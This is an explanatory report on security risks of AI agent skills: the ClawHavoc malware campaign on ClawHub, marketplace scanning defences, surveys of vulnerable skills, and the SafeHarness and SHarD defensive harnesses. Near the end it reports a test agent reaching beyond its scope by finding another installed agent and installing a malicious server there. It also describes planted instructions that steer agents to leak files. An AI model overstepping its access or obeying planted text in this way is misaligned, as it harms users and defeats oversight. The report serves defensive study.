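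All of these protections sometimes fail, so an agent that learns still needs permission rules and a sandbox that it can't rewrite. Git normally keeps its hooks in the `.git` folder, which Codex's sandbox makes read-only by default. An agent following a skill that says to install the leaking script there would have to request approval first.

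## Malicious skills on ClawHub and the defences against them

An unsafe skill can also come from a stranger. OpenClaw is a harness that connects agents to messaging services, and most of its users get their skills from its public marketplace, ClawHub, according to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026). In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub that tricked people into installing password-stealing programs.

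### Why installing a skill is like installing software

A skill's scripts run with whatever access the agent has. Its text can also do harm, because the agent treats it as instructions. OpenClaw can run commands, change files and use the network on the user's own computer, so VirusTotal warns that, without a sandbox, a bad skill puts practically the whole system at risk. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can misuse any account the agent is already logged in to.

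*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with browser extensions. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tested whether agents can find the right skill.) Browsers run extensions in a sandbox and extension stores check them moderately, whereas skills can run any code and marketplaces have checked them very little.

The researchers use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user approves and what a skill does. In December 2025, the security team Cato CTRL demonstrated it with a skill advertised as a GIF maker that could install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Liu and colleagues say that an approved skill can read files, download code and use the network without further prompts. That depends on the harness, since Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's classifier still apply after the agent has loaded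 a skill.

In documentation quoted by Liu and colleagues, Anthropic warns that skills "can introduce vulnerabilities" and tells users to "install only from trusted sources" and "thoroughly audit untrusted skills". This is good advice for a programmer, who can read the scripts, but much less useful to someone who installed OpenClaw to manage a calendar.

### What researchers found on ClawHub

The programmer Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw in 2025 as Clawdbot, and it became hugely popular in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January. On 1 February, the researcher Paul McCarty published a longer investigation on OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks such attacks. He had found 386 malicious skills by his last update on 3 February, according to Infosecurity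 Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*.

The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent named Alex helped with the work and narrates the report, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi judged 341 of the skills malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Many of these skills were advertised as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities or automatic updaters.

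On Macs, ClawHavoc installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and private files. Of the six malicious skills outside the campaign, three also delivered malware, two gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and one stole the agent's stored credentials.

By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, more than double its earlier count. But the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%.

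Koi's analysis of the malware leaves little doubt about its purpose, but Koi doesn't count victims or losses, so it is much less clear how many people were robbed. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that one account had published more than 300 malicious skills, and Infosecurity Magazine says that account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads. But a person could download one of these skills without installing the malware. Download counts are also easy to fake, as the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly had shown by inflating the popularity of a test skill, which many users then installed.

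### What the marketplace changed

McCarty told Infosecurity Magazine that he contacted OpenClaw several times and that Steinberger replied that he was too busy to deal with the problem. Most of the malicious skills were still available when McCarty updated his report.

OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on ClawHub, and made O'Reilly its lead security adviser. VirusTotal first compares each skill's digital fingerprint with its records. If it has no earlier analysis, it scans the files, and a language model describes what the skill does, such as opening sensitive data or running programs from elsewhere. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious. It repeats the scan daily in case a previously clean skill has become dangerous.

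OpenClaw acknowledges that a harmful request in plain English doesn't match any virus signature and that a clean scan doesn't prove a skill is safe. At first, the scan also ran only after publication.

ClawHub later moved its checks to before publication. IT Brief UK reports that each new version now goes through OpenClaw's own scanner, VirusTotal, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. A review system called ClawScan, which uses a Codex agent, weighs the results along with the skill's origin and history and rates the skill Clean, Suspicious or Malicious. SkillSpector's findings alone can't block a skill.

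New uploads stay in quarantine until this review is complete. If ClawHub's own scanner flags a skill as malicious, ClawHub hides everything from the same publisher. This is a sensible way to deal with an account that has 300 bad skills. ClawHub also attaches a Skill Card to each published skill. According to OpenClaw, the card contains facts that ClawHub has verified, including who published the skill, where it came from and what it can do.

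These changes address much of what went wrong in February. Catching the hardest cases still depends on a language model recognising harmful language, and the reviewing models in Codex and Claude Code sometimes miss dangerous actions.

### How common weak and malicious skills are

A skill can have a dangerous weakness even if its author meant no harm. For example, it may install the latest version of an outside program, so a bad release of that program would reach everyone who uses the skill. Surveys of weaknesses therefore produce much higher numbers than searches for malicious skills.

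Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two general marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills and others they couldn't use, which left 31,132 to scan. (*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) mistakenly gives 42,447 as the number scanned.) Their scanner combined fixed rules with small classifiers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the skills that looked suspicious.

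*ClawdPwned* compared OpenClaw skills with a standard list of security risks. Unit 42 reports that the security company Bitdefender searched OpenClaw's marketplace for malicious code and instructions in its first weeks.

| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two marketplaces | Any of 14 weaknesses | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same skills | High-severity weaknesses | 5.2% |
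| Koi, early February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | About 7.7% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 for OpenClaw | Likely malicious skills | 1.9% |
| Bitdefender | An early sample for OpenClaw | Malicious skills | About 17% |

Liu and colleagues measured how often their scanner was wrong. Two security researchers examined 200 skills by hand and found weaknesses in 63. The scanner flagged 60 of the 200, including eight false alarms, and missed 11 skills that had weaknesses. At the same rates, about 1,100 of the 8,126 skills it flagged in the full survey would be false alarms, and it would have missed about 1,500 skills with weaknesses. Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23% and 30% of the skills have a weakness.

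The 5.2% counts skills with patterns the researchers had classed as severe in advance, not skills confirmed to be malicious. The paper says these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but the scanner did not establish what each skill's author intended. Reading a login token counts as severe, for instance, but some legitimate tools have to do it. On the other hand, the survey left out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared, and some of those may have been malicious skills that somebody had already removed.

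Koi's results, by contrast, should contain few false alarms because of Yomtov's checks, but Koi doesn't estimate how many malicious skills it missed. Its percentage also depends almost entirely on one campaign, ClawHavoc. Among the other 2,522 skills, Koi found only six malicious ones, or about 0.2%. The results for OpenClaw may differ so widely because the researchers looked at different times or used different standards, and because one prolific attacker can change the percentage within days. None of them is a good estimate of the risk of installing a skill today.

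### Choosing a skill and limiting what it can do

Anthropic's advice amounts to two levels of trust, one for known sources and one for everything else. Barbaste and colleagues report that skill registries with trust tiers have appeared, which let a harness treat skills differently by source. A company might let agents load its own skills freely, require a scan for those from well-known publishers, and have a person read all others first. It would have to verify a skill's publisher and not just the skill's name, because Koi found 29 malicious skills whose names resembled that of ClawHub's own command-line tool.

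Some malicious skills will get through, so the harness should also give each skill only the access its job requires. The skill that stole the agent's stored credentials claimed to be a weather tool. A weather tool needs to contact a weather service but doesn't need to read credentials, so the harness could have prevented the theft by blocking the skill's access to them.

*ClawdPwned* recommends that each skill list the permissions it needs and that the harness ask the user to confirm individual actions. These lists are useful only if the harness enforces them, and even then they can't stop a skill from misusing access it needs. An email skill has to read the user's messages, so a malicious one could misuse them without exceeding its permissions.

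A skill may also be harmless when a user installs it and become dangerous later. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. Zenity Labs, which discovered this, found that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though, as with ClawHub, the number of downloads isn't the number of victims.

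A company can protect itself by installing a specific version of each skill and reviewing what has changed before it accepts an update. Refusing all updates would be a mistake, because some fix security weaknesses. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) points out that earlier security surveys examined skills at a single moment, so researchers know little about how skills normally change.

### SafeHarness

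Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, describe a harness built to limit the damage when harmful text reaches an agent. (They are not the Lin and Liu behind AHE.) Suppose an agent reads a webpage that contains a planted order to email a private file to a stranger. SafeHarness has four chances to prevent this:

1. It filters the page before the model reads it and labels the text as coming from an untrusted source.
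2. If the model still tries to send the email, the harness checks that the email tool is currently allowed and that nobody has altered the tool's description.
3. Fixed rules give the action a risk score. The harness approves a low score and blocks a high one, and sends anything in between to a second model. If that model is unsure, the harness asks it whether the user's request or planted text is the more likely cause of the action.
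4. If the cause is planted text, the harness blocks the email, restores the last saved copy of the agent's files and memory, and reduces the agent's access.

The harness sorts tools into five classes, from those that only read to those that can destroy data. After one detected attack, it turns off the destructive tools. After another, it also turns off network tools, and it continues with each further attack until the agent can only read. It restores one class after each run of safe actions, such as five in a row. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions broke a rule, the second model also starts checking actions that the rules alone would have approved.

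Lin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without its reasoning mode, on 200 tasks in three harnesses. They ran each task without an attack and with five kinds of attack. The table shows how often the agent behaved unsafely, excluding runs in which it gave no meaningful response.

| Harness | Reasoning | No protection | Safety rules in the prompt | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Off | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% |
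| ReAct | On | 57.3% | 43.1% | 34.6% |
| Agent with a critic | Off | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
| Agent with a critic | On | 48.2% | 39.3% | 33.8% |
| Agent that saves skills | Off | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% |
| Agent that saves skills | On | 61.8% | 49.5% | 38.1% |

SafeHarness had the lowest rate in every row and cut unsafe behaviour by an average of 38%, but between 20% and 38% of attacks still succeeded. The paper's text reports that the rate fell by about 23 points in all three harnesses with reasoning on, but its own results show a fall of only 14.5 points for the agent with a critic.

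Putting safety rules in the prompt achieved more than half of the average improvement. It also worked better in all six cases than two filters that checked the agent from outside its harness. With the critic, SafeHarness reduced the share of tasks completed from 86.5% to 77.9% (reasoning off). The agent also finished slightly more attacked tasks safely with the prompt (62.3%) than with SafeHarness (59.4%). SafeHarness is clearly better at preventing unsafe behaviour, but a developer should try the prompt first, because it takes almost no effort, and then measure how much SafeHarness adds.

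The tools in the experiment were simulated. In real use, restoring a saved copy can recover a deleted file but can't recall a sent email. GPT-4o-mini was both the second model inside SafeHarness and the judge of the final results, so a danger it overlooked could pass both checks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that judges may share blind spots and that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defences. None of the attacks used an installed skill, so the results are only indirect evidence about a marketplace like ClawHub.

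### Sending out protection through a shared harness

Gore points out that SafeHarness would be hard to adopt for a team that already uses someone else's harness, because its parts are built into every stage of the agent's work. In July 2026 he tested a simpler approach, in which a security team puts existing controls into a shared harness that developers install with one command. He built this harness, SHarD, by adding seven files to Pi and changing one existing file, without altering Pi's core code.

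SHarD has three controls. When it starts, it checks whether it is inside an operating-system sandbox and, if not, restarts itself in one. A hook blocks two commands that delete files and folders. The third control is a skill that tells the agent to send the web address of any new skill to an outside scanner before reading the skill.

Gore ran 23 simple tests and gave one point for a pass and half a point for a mixed result. Pi scored 52.3% without the controls and 78.3% with them. SHarD passed every test of its three controls, and so did Claude Code when Gore installed similar controls on it directly. Codex scored 75% on the same tests, partly because one deletion test still failed and the sandbox's network filter wouldn't work alongside Codex's own.

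The perfect score leaves out nine tests of harmful content. Gore tried a filter for such content in Claude Code and Codex, but it triggered in only one of the nine tests and wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack, so he didn't include it in SHarD. The other categories are small too. Judging by the scores, only two tests covered the deletion rules. Gore also set the agents to allow all actions by default, so the improvement over a product's normal protections would probably be smaller.

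Gore asked the unprotected Pi agent to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers, so the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. This accidentally compromised an agent Gore wasn't testing. A sandbox that kept Pi's agent out of Claude Code's folders would have prevented it.

The instruction to use the skill scanner is only guidance. The agent followed it in Gore's tests, but a hook that blocked unscanned skills from loading would be more reliable. Scanning was also slow, taking about two to eight minutes in tests that took no more than 30 seconds without it.

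Gore did all this alone in a small laboratory. His results show that a harness can deliver working controls, but they don't show that a security team has protected a company this way. The approach would still save developers from having to choose and configure each control themselves. But an attacker who took over the shared harness could weaken the protection of everyone who uses it. SHarD's installer downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately, a practice that Liu and colleagues rate as high severity when they find it in a skill. A company that distributes controls like this should therefore give its developers a fixed version that it has checked, and review every update before sending it out.
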